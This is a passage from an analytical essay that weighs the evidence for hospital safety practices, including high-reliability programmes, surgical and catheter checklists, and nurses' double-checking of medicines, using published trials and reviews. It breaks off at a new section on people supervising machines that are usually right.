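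Serious events are also rare enough for chance to matter. The Ohio hospitals began with about 0.9 serious events for every 10,000 days of patient care. At that rate, a single hospital providing 100,000 days a year would expect nine, and a fall of 55% would leave four. Even if nothing had changed, the hospital would have about a one in twenty chance of recording four or fewer in a year. A hospital that starts a programme because it has just had a terrible year will probably improve anyway. Someone must also judge whether each injury came from a departure from good practice, which is awkward in a hospital that has publicly committed to zero serious events.

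Later reviewers found little evidence that was better. *Examining the impact of implementing high-reliability organization principles on patient safety outcomes* (Fricke, Galligan and colleagues, 2025), a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found only two studies that met its criteria. That count comes from *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026), a review in PLOS Global Public Health. The later review used looser criteria and included eleven studies from 3,305 search results, but it did not assess their quality.

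They conclude that the principles are associated with safer care, but the results for serious harm are mixed. Across 32 children's hospitals that worked together from 2012 to 2015, serious safety events fell by 32%, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days. This fall was smaller than those in the 2019 review but on a much larger scale, and again there was no control group. In another study, researchers scored 25 children's hospitals on how fully they had adopted the principles. Hospitals with higher overall scores did not have significantly less serious harm, though those with a stronger safety culture did.

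*A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022) describes a veterans' hospital in Missouri that tried the programme from 2016 to 2018. Reports of events that could have caused serious harm fell from 103.9 to 41.9 per 10,000 patients. Morales and colleagues list this hospital among those where serious events fell, but they also report that events in which patients died or suffered permanent injury did not change significantly.

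### The study with a comparison group

The VA introduced the programme nationally in stages, which made a fairer test possible. *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework in a Large Integrated Health Care* (Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues, 2024) followed 139 facilities from 2019 to 2023. It compared changes at the 18 facilities that started in 2019 with changes at the 54 that started in 2020 and the 67 that started in 2021, taken together.

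Staff attitudes improved somewhat more at the first eighteen than at the others. Teamwork scores rose by 4.87 at the eighteen and 4.41 at the others, and scores for openness about errors rose by 4.95 and 3.25 respectively. The eighteen also reported more safety events. But according to Morales and colleagues, events that harmed patients rose slightly at the eighteen and fell at the others, and the two groups did not differ significantly in serious events.

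Morales and colleagues suggest that staff at the eighteen had become better at noticing and reporting harm. They may well be right, since the programme encourages people to report errors. If so, we can't use the number of reports to judge whether patients were safer. Sawyer and colleagues treated a rise in reported close calls as a good sign, whereas the Missouri researchers were pleased when reports of potentially serious events fell. Both readings are reasonable, but the number of reports is a weak test if either a rise or a fall can count as success.

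The study also does not show that the programme failed. All the comparison facilities had joined by 2021, so for much of the period the researchers were comparing early starters with late ones, which would hide a real benefit. The comparison could also have overstated the benefit, because the VA had picked the first eighteen facilities for their readiness, including better safety performance, committed leaders and engaged staff. Those facilities might have improved more than the rest without any programme. The Berkeley group had faced a similar problem because it chose organisations that had already succeeded.

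Many researchers measure staff attitudes instead of harm, because surveys are cheap and every employee can answer one, but the two aren't reliably linked. At Cincinnati, serious events fell by two-thirds while staff became less positive about how openly people communicated. *Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation on patient handling injury* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) covered 124 VA facilities. Those with the longest-running programmes scored 3.83 out of 5 on a staff survey about high reliability, against 3.75 for the rest, but neither the score nor the length of the programme was related to how often staff were injured while lifting and moving patients. A manager who saw only the survey would have thought things were going well. This evidence is indirect, because the programmes were aimed mainly at protecting patients.

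### A study that could settle the question

The VA reviewers thought randomised trials impractical for programmes this complicated, and proposed comparing early hospitals with others on a waiting list. The VA was going to make some hospitals wait anyway, so it could have drawn lots for the order, which would have prevented the best prepared from getting a head start. The last hospitals would have to wait at least three years, because the reviewers associated better results with programmes that had run for two years or more.

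Harm would have to be measured without relying on what staff choose to report. Outside clinicians could read a random sample of patient records from every hospital, without knowing which hospitals had started the programme, and count the injuries caused by care.

The trial should also control for the effect of extra spending. Nationwide increased its quality improvement staff from 8 to 33 and their budget from $690,000 to $3.3 million, and 25 more people might prevent a good deal of harm whatever principles they followed. A third group of hospitals could receive the same sum to spend on nurses or equipment as they saw fit.

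Such a trial would be large but possible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% fall in serious events, researchers would need about 150 such events in the comparison group. At the Ohio hospitals' starting rate, 17 hospitals with 100,000 patient days a year each would have that many in one year, and a similar number of hospitals would have to run the programme. In practice the trial would need more because hospitals differ, but the VA had 139 hospitals.

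Hospital managers could use a trial like this to decide whether to buy the programme, because hospitals injure patients one at a time and often enough for researchers to count. Meltdowns at nuclear plants are so rare that no trial could run long enough to show whether the same principles can prevent them. A plant's owner would have to rely on near misses, which staff may hide, and on engineers' judgement of how far a fault could spread before anyone understood it.

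## Do checklists work when hospitals are told to use them?

Programmes that try to change a whole hospital's habits are hard to test, partly because no two hospitals carry them out in the same way. A checklist should be easier to test because it fits on a sheet of paper, a hospital can start using it on a known date, and surgeons operate on enough patients for researchers to count deaths. Two medical checklists have had large tests, one for surgery and one for inserting catheters in intensive care. Both were strikingly successful at first but gave disappointing results when health authorities spread them more widely.

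### Eight hospitals, then a whole province

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud in three stages. Before the anaesthetic, staff check the patient's identity and allergies, among other things. Before the first cut, the team pauses for a "time out". Everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes any difficult steps, and the team confirms that the patient has had any antibiotics they need within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the operating room, a nurse confirms that no needles or sponges are missing.

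In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a checklist at eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications from 11% to 7%. Atul Gawande, the senior author, said there should be "no time wasted" in introducing such checklists, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). The United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had already set up national programmes.

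Ontario later encouraged all its hospitals to adopt a surgical checklist. For *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues asked each acute care hospital when it had done so, then compared the three months before that date with three months after. The 101 hospitals compared performed 109,341 procedures in the first period and 106,370 in the second. After statistical adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital or within 30 days was 0.71% before and 0.65% after. The risk of complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

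### What the Ontario figures rule out

The odds ratio for death in Ontario was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.03. An odds ratio compares the odds of dying after the change with the odds before it. When deaths are this rare, it is almost the same as comparing the risks, so 0.91 means about 9% fewer deaths. The interval covers the effects that fit the data reasonably well, from 20% fewer deaths to 3% more.

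At the old death rate, about 755 of the 106,370 patients in the second period would have died. The interval runs from about 150 fewer deaths to about 23 more, and the best estimate is between 60 and 70 fewer. If that estimate is right, the checklist saved a useful number of lives at very little cost. "Not significant" means only that chance could also have produced a difference of this size, so the study doesn't show that the checklist saved nobody.

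Ontario's interval for deaths does rule out anything like a halving across the province. The eight-hospital result corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.53, well below the interval's lower limit of 0.80. The contrast is sharper for complications, where Ontario's interval of 0.90 to 1.03 excludes a fall of much more than a tenth, while Haynes and colleagues had found a fall of over a third in the eight hospitals.

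But the first study's estimate for deaths was imprecise, because it was based on only about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after. The usual formula gives an interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.82, which just overlaps with Ontario's interval, where both include a fall in deaths of about a fifth. The four hospitals in rich countries, one of them in Toronto, had about 18 deaths before and 11 after, and that difference was not significant. So the first study did not provide strong evidence that a checklist would save many lives in a place like Ontario.

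### The same five steps in Michigan and England

A central venous catheter is a narrow tube that doctors insert into a large vein, with its tip near the heart, to give drugs and fluids. It can also let bacteria straight into the blood. The Keystone project in Michigan asked intensive care staff to do five things: wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, use full sterile coverings, prefer the vein under the collarbone, and remove any catheter the patient no longer needed. A nurse with a checklist watched each insertion and was supposed to stop any doctor who missed a step.

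*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) reports that the average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter days to 1.4 after eighteen months. (A catheter day is one patient with a catheter for one day.) The units kept up the improvement for another eighteen months.

England's National Patient Safety Agency ran a programme called Matching Michigan from 2009 to 2011, and nearly every intensive care unit in the country took part. *'Matching Michigan'*, by Bion, Richardson and colleagues, reports a rate of 3.7 for the first group of adult units to join and 1.48 for all groups by the end, almost the same as Michigan's final figure.

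Because the English units joined in four groups, researchers could compare those already in the programme with those still waiting. Infections fell just as fast in the waiting units, and the fall did not speed up after staff were trained. Infections that patients picked up before reaching intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell in parallel. Researchers using a simple before-and-after comparison, as in the original Michigan study, would probably have credited the programme with the whole 60% fall.

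The comparison may understate the programme's effect. The waiting units knew they would join later and were under the same national pressure to reduce infections, so they don't show what would have happened without any campaign. The infection counts are also rough. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012) found that English units differed in when they sent blood for testing and in what they counted as a catheter infection. A unit that tests less blood will find fewer infections, even if nobody means to deceive. England later set up a standard national system for counting these infections, which *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* describes.

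The Keystone project began without a comparison group, but later research suggests its effect was at least partly real. Deaths in hospital fell more at 95 Keystone hospitals than at 364 others in the region, although deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. In a randomised trial elsewhere, hospitals that used the programme reduced infections faster than the general trend.

### What else Michigan did

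The table compares the two programmes, using details from Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*.

| | Keystone | Matching Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | A university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
| How new the steps were | The checklist was new to the units | Nearly all the steps had been national policy since 2007 |
| Contact between units | Workshops every six months and regular conference calls | Two training events, then poorly attended online meetings |
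| Infections per 1,000 catheter days at the start | 7.7 | 3.7 in the first group |

Dixon-Woods and her co-authors argued in 2011 that people who credited Michigan's success to a "simple checklist" had missed most of what happened. Units joined voluntarily, and as more joined, staying out became embarrassing. At workshops of up to five hundred people, the organisers told the story of Josie King, an eighteen-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also showed how widely infection rates varied between units, which made it harder for doctors to see infections as unavoidable.

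Each unit wrote its own version of the checklist, keeping the main principles. The organisers invited nurses to telephone them if a doctor refused to stop. No nurse asked them to step in, but some threatened to call them, and the threat was effective. A few doctors rang to complain that the programme was stirring up a revolution among the nurses. This backing put nurses in much the same position as the sailor who can halt a landing without asking an officer.

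The paper compares hospitals that copy only the checklist to islanders in a story by the physicist Richard Feynman. The islanders built imitation runways after the war and waited for the cargo planes to return. The paper's explanation is plausible, but two of its five authors had led the Keystone project, and nobody had studied the units while the project was running. The paper can't establish whether the workshops, the nurses' authority or the confidential feedback on infection rates made the difference.

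In England, researchers spent about 910 hours observing 19 intensive care units, 17 of which were in the Matching Michigan programme, and interviewed 98 staff. Staff at one unit said the programme had transformed their work. At five others it had boosted efforts already under way, and at the remaining eleven it had made little difference. Many staff felt that the government was ordering them to solve a problem they had already solved, and in one unit somebody had crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and written "Exceeding Michigan".

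Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that they should use the checklist during the insertion, and staff in only two consistently did so. Yet hygiene was mostly very good, even in the two units outside the programme. Staff had learned the five steps from years of earlier campaigns and could follow them without reading from a list. Dixon-Woods and colleagues concluded that the steps work, but units can come to follow them by several routes.

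Staff in the transformed unit had not known how high their infection rate was, and the figures shocked them. A senior doctor then had nurses watch him insert catheters and encouraged them to interrupt, to show junior doctors that the rules applied to everyone. Elsewhere, a junior doctor described inserting catheters with gloves as the only protective clothing, because the consultant did it that way and would not allow anything else. A checklist would not have helped that doctor much unless someone could have overruled the consultant.

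### Did the first studies exaggerate?

The disappointing results have at least three possible explanations, and more than one may be true. The early studies may have overstated the benefit, patients may have been getting safer anyway, or staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

There is good reason to suspect that the surgical study exaggerated the checklist's benefit. Each of the eight hospitals had a local project leader, its managers' support and a full-time data collector. The researchers visited, helped with training and told each hospital where its care was weak. The study therefore tested a small, well-supported programme that included a checklist, and Ontario's hospitals could hardly all expect that much help.

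Results at two of the hospitals, which the paper identifies only by number, suggest that the checklist worked differently from place to place. At one, in a poorer country, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Antibiotics prevent such infections, so the checklist very probably helped. Complications at the other hospitals combined fell from about 10% to 7%, still a large improvement.

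At one hospital in a rich country, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% after teams started using the checklist, a bigger drop than chance would usually produce. Yet teams there had carried out all six measured safety steps in 94% of operations both before and after the change. The new briefings and team introductions may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how well teams did them. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the results, but the teams without an observer also knew about the study.

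### Were patients getting safer anyway?

General improvement is the best-supported explanation for England's falling catheter infections, but it fits the surgical results less well. Haynes and colleagues kept their study under a year because outcomes seldom change that much in so short a time. They also cited American surgical data for 2007 that showed no substantial change in deaths or complications.

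General improvement can't explain why the Ontario study found so little, either. If surgery there was becoming safer for other reasons, patients in the later three months would have done better even without a checklist, and the 9% fall would overstate its benefit. Earlier progress may still have left less room for the checklist to reduce deaths. Before the checklist, Ontario's death rate was already less than half the rate at the eight hospitals, though the two studies covered different mixes of operations.

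### Ticked but not done

A hospital can report when it adopted a checklist without knowing how its surgical teams use it. Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026), in *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, compared what teams recorded with what they did in 212 procedures between May 2021 and December 2022. The procedures took place in a hybrid operating room, where surgeons work inside blood vessels with the help of imaging equipment. Cameras filmed the time out, and the researchers scored the videos.

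On average, the teams recorded 95.5% of the items as complete, but the researchers saw them complete only 46.8%. The records generally overstated completion, and the only clear exception was confirming the patient's name. Teams started the time out in 87.7% of procedures. Even if the 46.8% average counts the remaining procedures as zero, teams that started the time out completed only a little over half the items on average. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time out and less likely to do it thoroughly.

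This was one room in one hospital. Also, an item that nobody mentions aloud may still be in order, since a surgeon may have looked at the scans ten minutes earlier and seen no need to say so. But the surgeon is meant to say it aloud so that somebody else can notice a mistake, which they can't do if the surgeon stays silent.

Cullati, Le Du and colleagues (2013), in *Is the Surgical Safety Checklist successfully conducted*, observed about 80 planned operations at the University Hospitals of Geneva in 2010. They counted an item as properly checked only if one person confirmed it and another validated the answer. Teams held the time out in 99% of cases, so an auditor who asked only whether it had taken place would have found almost full compliance. But teams properly checked every item in only 13% of cases. For the final check, before the patient left the room, the figure was 3%.

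Poor use could therefore explain much of the Ontario result, but neither study covered Ontario's hospitals. To find out whether better use would have saved more patients there, researchers would have to measure what teams actually did and compare it with their patients' outcomes.

### The Norwegian trial

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, came closer to such a test. In 2009 and 2010, five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist one after another, in an order the researchers drew by lot, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. The VA's staged programme lacked this random order.

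Complications followed 19.9% of operations before the checklist was introduced, and 11.5% of those where teams used all three parts of it. Across all 3,083 operations after its introduction, including those where teams skipped some or all of the checklist, the rate was 12.4%. The 12.4% figure is the fairer comparison, because teams may be most likely to skip a checklist when an operation is already going badly. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been due to chance.

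This is much better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but complications were also less common than before in the 820 operations where teams skipped part or all of the checklist. Subtracting the published totals shows that about 15% of these operations led to complications, which is worse than with the full checklist but clearly better than the 19.9% before it. Partial use may have helped, since teams did at least some of the checklist in 613 of the 820. The mix of operations had also changed. Orthopaedics started using the checklist first, so its share rose from 33% of operations before the checklist to 55% of those with the full checklist, while the shares of brain surgery and general surgery fell.

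After Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, date and the patients' health, the odds of a complication were still nearly twice as high without the checklist. But drawing lots among only five departments gives limited protection against coincidence. If a busy department hired a better ward team in the month it started using the checklist, the resulting drop in complications would look like an effect of the checklist.

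Later reviews have not settled how large the benefit is. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) assessed three meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. All three linked the surgical checklist to about a quarter fewer deaths and roughly 25% to 45% fewer complications. González Mariño rated confidence in all three as "critically low". The meta-analyses had not properly accounted for the chance that disappointing results went unpublished, and most of the underlying studies were observational. Hospitals that use the checklist reliably may also give better care in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

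González Mariño thought randomised trials of the checklist were no longer advisable, because so many countries already use it. But a health service could still randomise how hospitals use it, for example by giving half of them regular feedback from video recordings while the rest carried on as before. If complications fell faster in the hospitals that got feedback, poor use would be a much stronger explanation for results like Ontario's.

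### When a checklist helps

The benefit of a checklist depends largely on how many more patients get a step because of it and how much harm that step prevents. Suppose that giving antibiotics at the right time cuts the risk of wound infection from 8% to 4%. A hospital that raises the share of patients who get them on time from 30% to 96% will cut its infection rate from 6.8% to about 4.2%. A hospital that starts at 90% and also reaches 96% will go from 4.4% to about 4.2%, which prevents only two or three infections per thousand patients.

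To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller improvement, researchers would need about 110,000 operations before the change and as many after it, roughly the size of the Ontario study. A good hospital may therefore get a real benefit that it could never detect in its own records. The same arithmetic helps explain why a checklist can work very well in a pilot at struggling hospitals but seem to do almost nothing across a rich province.

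The evidence for checklists is strongest where staff often miss steps that are known to prevent harm. Checklists also seem to help more when someone in the room can stop the work, respected senior staff follow the list themselves, and doctors trust their unit's infection figures. The evidence for these three conditions is weaker because it comes mostly from interviews and observation, and nobody has tested each condition separately.

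A manager considering requiring a checklist could first have someone watch fifty operations and note which steps the teams miss. If they miss very few, the list will mostly add paperwork. If they miss many, the manager needs to find out why, and the reason may have little to do with memory. In the first surgical study, three of the eight hospitals had to start giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, because patients often waited a long time between the dose and the operation. After the checklist is introduced, someone needs to watch another fifty operations, because the completed forms may show 95% compliance whether or not anything has changed.

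## Does a second checker catch what the first one missed?

A surgical team can follow a checklist that includes counting the sponges and still miscount them. Many organisations rely on a second person to catch such mistakes. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026), Johanna Westbrook, an Australian patient safety researcher, traces the practice in hospitals to the 1960s, when American hospitals borrowed the principle of redundancy from engineering and had two nurses check a medicine before giving it. The practice spread around the world, although nobody had tested whether it reduced errors.

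### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose a worker makes an error in one job out of 100, and a checker misses one error in 100. If the checker's misses have nothing to do with the worker's errors, we can multiply the two rates (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). Adding the checker then cuts the jobs that go out with an error from one in 100 to one in 10,000.

Engineers use the same multiplication for aircraft parts, and *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains why they find it useful. American regulators want the critical systems of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, and no laboratory could run a test long enough to demonstrate that. Engineers can reach such a figure on paper by multiplying the failure rates of two or three backups.

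The multiplication is valid only if the checker is as likely to catch this worker's errors as anyone else's. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980; final edition 1983) describes the standard method nuclear engineers use to allow for cases where that isn't true, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Its formulas give the probability that a person fails at a task when the task before it has failed. In the table, N is the checker's miss rate when working independently, and the worker errs once in 100 times.

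| Dependence | Checker's miss rate | With N = 0.01 | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.0595 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.151 | about 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | about 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

Each formula is a weighted average. Under high dependence, the checker automatically repeats the worker's error half the time and checks independently the other half, with a miss rate of 0.01. The overall miss rate is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.505, so the second check catches only about half the errors. Under low dependence, the checker automatically repeats the error one time in 20, but still misses about six times as many errors as a fully independent checker would.

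A better checker hardly helps when dependence is high. If the checker becomes ten times more careful, so that N falls to 0.001, an independent check lets through one error in 100,000, but a highly dependent one still lets through about one in 200. Adding more checkers doesn't help much either. If each depends as heavily on the one before, it takes seven to match one independent checker.

The weights of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 are guesses. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) reproduce the formulas from the 1983 edition and point out that they had no documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them once there were data, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years.

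Yang and Park tried to estimate the weight from students who started up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. But only 12 to 16 students attempted each pair, and the same student did both actions, so the results are weak evidence about dependence between two people. Yang and Park also assumed that, without dependence, a student would get an action wrong only once in 1,000 times. Between 6% and 33% of the students got the earlier action of each pair wrong, so some of the apparent dependence may just reflect how often beginners make mistakes.

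### Why two people make the same mistake

A second check can depend on the first because the first person has told the checker the answer. Suppose one parent of the feverish child holds up the syringe and asks, "Five millilitres, yes?" The other now expects to see five and will probably see it. Researchers call this a primed check.

Even if neither parent speaks, both may have learned the dose from the same out-of-date leaflet. Downer describes a similar failure on a three-engine Lockheed airliner. The same maintenance staff refitted the oil lines on all three engines without the rings that stop leaks, and more than one engine failed in flight. Although the engines were separate machines, they all depended on one team's understanding of the job.

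Deference has a similar effect. If one parent is a doctor, the other may hesitate to question the dose. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient. Pairs told to double-check found more of the planted errors than pairs told to single-check, but many errors still went undetected. In some pairs, one nurse raised a concern and the other wrongly reassured her.

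Each of two checkers may take less care because the other is going to look. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, surveyed 274 nurses at three Swiss hospitals. They found that 95% of the nurses were reassured that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared. About 30% thought some colleagues relied too much on the second person, though only 15% said this of themselves. Nearly half said that both people sometimes make the same mistake, such as a calculation error. Yet 92% thought the extra safety justified the time and staff.

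Some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Two conscientious nurses can both misread the same smudged decimal point, even if they have never met. Downer gives the example of jet engines designed to survive birds of up to four pounds. A twenty-pound swan will threaten all of them, however differently their makers built them.

### Sagan's warning about adding guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials wanted more guards at nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan, who had earlier studied near misses with nuclear weapons, warned that more guards could make a plant less secure, and gave three reasons.

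An extra component may fail in a way that disables all the others. Downer shows that two engines can be safer than four, using an example with deliberately unreliable engines. The aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is 2.8%, mostly from explosions. With four, the chance that all of them stop is negligible, but twice as many engines can explode, so the total rises to 3.9%. Likewise, an extra guard may be working for the attackers, and an extra checker may change a correct dose to a wrong one.

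People also take less care when they know others are checking, which Sagan called social shirking. Machines don't do this, so the engineers' formulas leave it out. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspected social shirking in the reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in the reviews. Norman thought fewer reviewers might have caught the fault, but the actual reviewers may also have missed it because none of them was assigned to check the switches.

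Sagan's third reason was that people take more risks when they believe they have a backup. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes him applying this to *Challenger*. The booster joint had two O-rings, and on the night before the launch, engineers feared that the cold would stop the primary one from sealing. Four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer at first supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the secondary ring, which the cold had also stiffened.

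Shirking matters most for checkers, and Sagan's argument about it depends heavily on his assumptions. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) writes that Sagan assumed one guard working alone is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards would then stop 84% of attacks, five would stop 56%, and six would stop none. Bunn changed only the size of the reduction, making it 15% of each guard's current effectiveness. Five guards would then stop 92% of attacks and six would stop 91%.

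No public data showed which version was closer to the truth, so Bunn proposed testing this in the mock attacks that plants already staged. Even in Sagan's version, two guards are better than one. Each guard would have to shirk enough to fall from 75% to below 50% before the pair did worse than a single guard, and that is a large drop. Sagan's argument is therefore a stronger objection to adding a sixth signature to a form than to adding a second.

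### What 298 nurses did

Westbrook and her colleagues studied double-checking at a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016, where trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The hospital required a second nurse to check most medicines independently, without hearing any details from the first, and its written policy gave step-by-step instructions.

The rule covered 3,563 of the doses. Nurses double-checked 93% of them, but the first nurse had primed the second in nearly every case. Only 36 doses, or 1%, got an independent check.

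A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared each dose with the child's records. The team counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, however minor. It found 72 errors per 100 doses with a completed second check and 71 per 100 without. After adjustment for differences between nurses and patients, the odds ratio was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.21.

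The researchers found no evidence that a primed check was better than a single check. But only 231 doses went without a full second check, too few for a precise comparison, and the interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit. The time required is clearer. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, not counting the time spent finding her.

For 1,577 doses on the same wards, the hospital let nurses decide whether to get a second check, and they asked for one on 416. Only seven of these checks were independent, yet the checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, and the difference remained after adjustment. Priming evidently doesn't make a check worthless. Nurses may ask for a check when they have a particular doubt, and a colleague who knows about the doubt can focus on it. Nurses who ask may also be more careful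 in ways the observers didn't record.

Earlier research left the value of double-checking largely unsettled. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies, three of which were good quality. Of those three, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses did the check. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

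### A trial of checks that were independent

Nurses on the wards hardly ever checked independently, so Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) had to use simulations to study the practice in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*. They recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals for 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair of nurses used both single checks and independent double checks, in random order. The nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 opportunities to detect an error that the researchers had planted.

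Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%. After adjustment, the detection rate was 11% higher with double checks (95% confidence interval 1% to 21%), but they took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

If two nurses each miss 33.7% of errors and check independently, both should miss only 11.4%, so the pair should catch 88.6%. THERP's formula for high dependence predicts 77.5%, almost exactly the pair's actual rate in the trial. The match is so close partly by luck, because the trial's margin of error would also allow dependence well above or below that level. Still, these nurses had been told to check separately, and the second check caught only about a third of the errors that a single check would have missed.

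Part of the shortfall came from nurses checking less carefully when a colleague would check after them. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker of a pair. Double checking gave this group no significant benefit. They caught 73% of errors with single checks and 67% with double checks, while more experienced nurses caught 63% and 83%. The difference between the groups is large, but it comes from a secondary analysis of a fairly small trial, so a hospital would be unwise to base its rota on it.

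Another part may come from errors that are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose half the planted errors are obvious and half are subtle, and a nurse misses 5% of the obvious ones and 62% of the subtle ones. Alone, she catches about two-thirds of all the errors. Two such nurses who work separately and with full effort will catch nearly all the obvious errors but only 62% of the subtle ones, or about 81% overall. Telling them to check more independently can't close that gap. They would need a clearer label or a different way of checking.

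Westbrook has used the trial to argue against mandatory double-checking. She writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs. This must refer to each nurse's own performance, because the pairs caught more errors than single nurses did, which her article doesn't mention. Her stronger argument is that nurses overwhelmingly thought independent checks unworkable on a busy ward. The simulation may also have made both methods look more effective than they would be on a real ward, because nurses who meet a planted error in every second dose have good reason to stay alert.

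### Why nurses skip the check or hollow it out

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of whether nurses follow double-checking rules and how hospitals have tried to get them to comply. The usual obstacles were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Nurses also skipped checks deliberately when they judged the risk to be low or felt sure of themselves and their colleagues. Most of this resembles what Koppel and colleagues found with barcode scanners, in that the rule required time, space and staff that the ward didn't have.

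A nurse who needs two signatures but can't find ten quiet minutes can easily get them by reading the label aloud while a colleague nods. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation exercise in which hospital staff carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double check. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the item checked most often.

Four of the 14 studies tested remedies, including posters, training with feedback, and barcode systems that record who checked what. Zhao and colleagues report that several of these improved adherence, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent. Adherence is also a doubtful goal if a signature is enough to count as adherence. Raising it from 93% to 100% in Sydney would mostly have produced more primed checks.

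### Where a second check earns its time

As a rough calculation, suppose one dose in 100 contains a serious error. If nurses did as well as in the trial, single checks of 10,000 doses would miss about 34 of the 100 errors, and independent double checks would miss about 22. At 6.4 minutes each, the second checks would take about 1,070 hours, or about 90 hours of nursing for each extra error caught. That much time may be justified for a chemotherapy drug that can kill, but not for vitamins.

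Westbrook would let nurses decide when they need a second check. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines and saw no rise in errors or deaths over 40 months and 4,417 patients. Few children die of medication errors, though, so a rise in errors would hardly have changed the death rate. A British project, NIHR SafetyNet's *Single and Safe Intervention for MEDication administration (SaSI-MEDs)* (2025), is developing a way to drop unnecessary double checks and will test whether this saves money without harming more patients.

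The Sydney results support letting nurses decide when to get a second check for most medicines, since the checks they chose were the ones that seemed to work. But a nurse asks for help only when she has a doubt, and she may have none when she is wrong. What Reason calls mistakes, errors in which the plan itself is wrong, feel right to the person making them, so a nurse who is confidently wrong about a dose won't ask for a check. This is a reason to keep a compulsory check for a short list of drugs with which one error can be fatal. Zhao and colleagues also recommend requiring checks only in higher-risk situations and providing the staff to do them properly.

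For those drugs, a hospital could design the check so that its independence doesn't depend on two busy people keeping quiet. The second nurse could get the prescription and the child's weight, work out the dose and write it down before seeing the syringe. Downer describes US Navy navigators who do something similar, fixing the ship's position once by satellite and again from landmarks on shore. If the two positions agree, copying is unlikely to be the reason.

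## Can people supervise a machine that is usually right?

A nurse who checks a colleague's work also prepares medicines herself, so she stays in practice and knows what mistakes look like. People who check a machine may have neither advantage, because they no longer do the work themselves and, if the machine is good, hardly ever see it fail.

### What automation leaves for people to do

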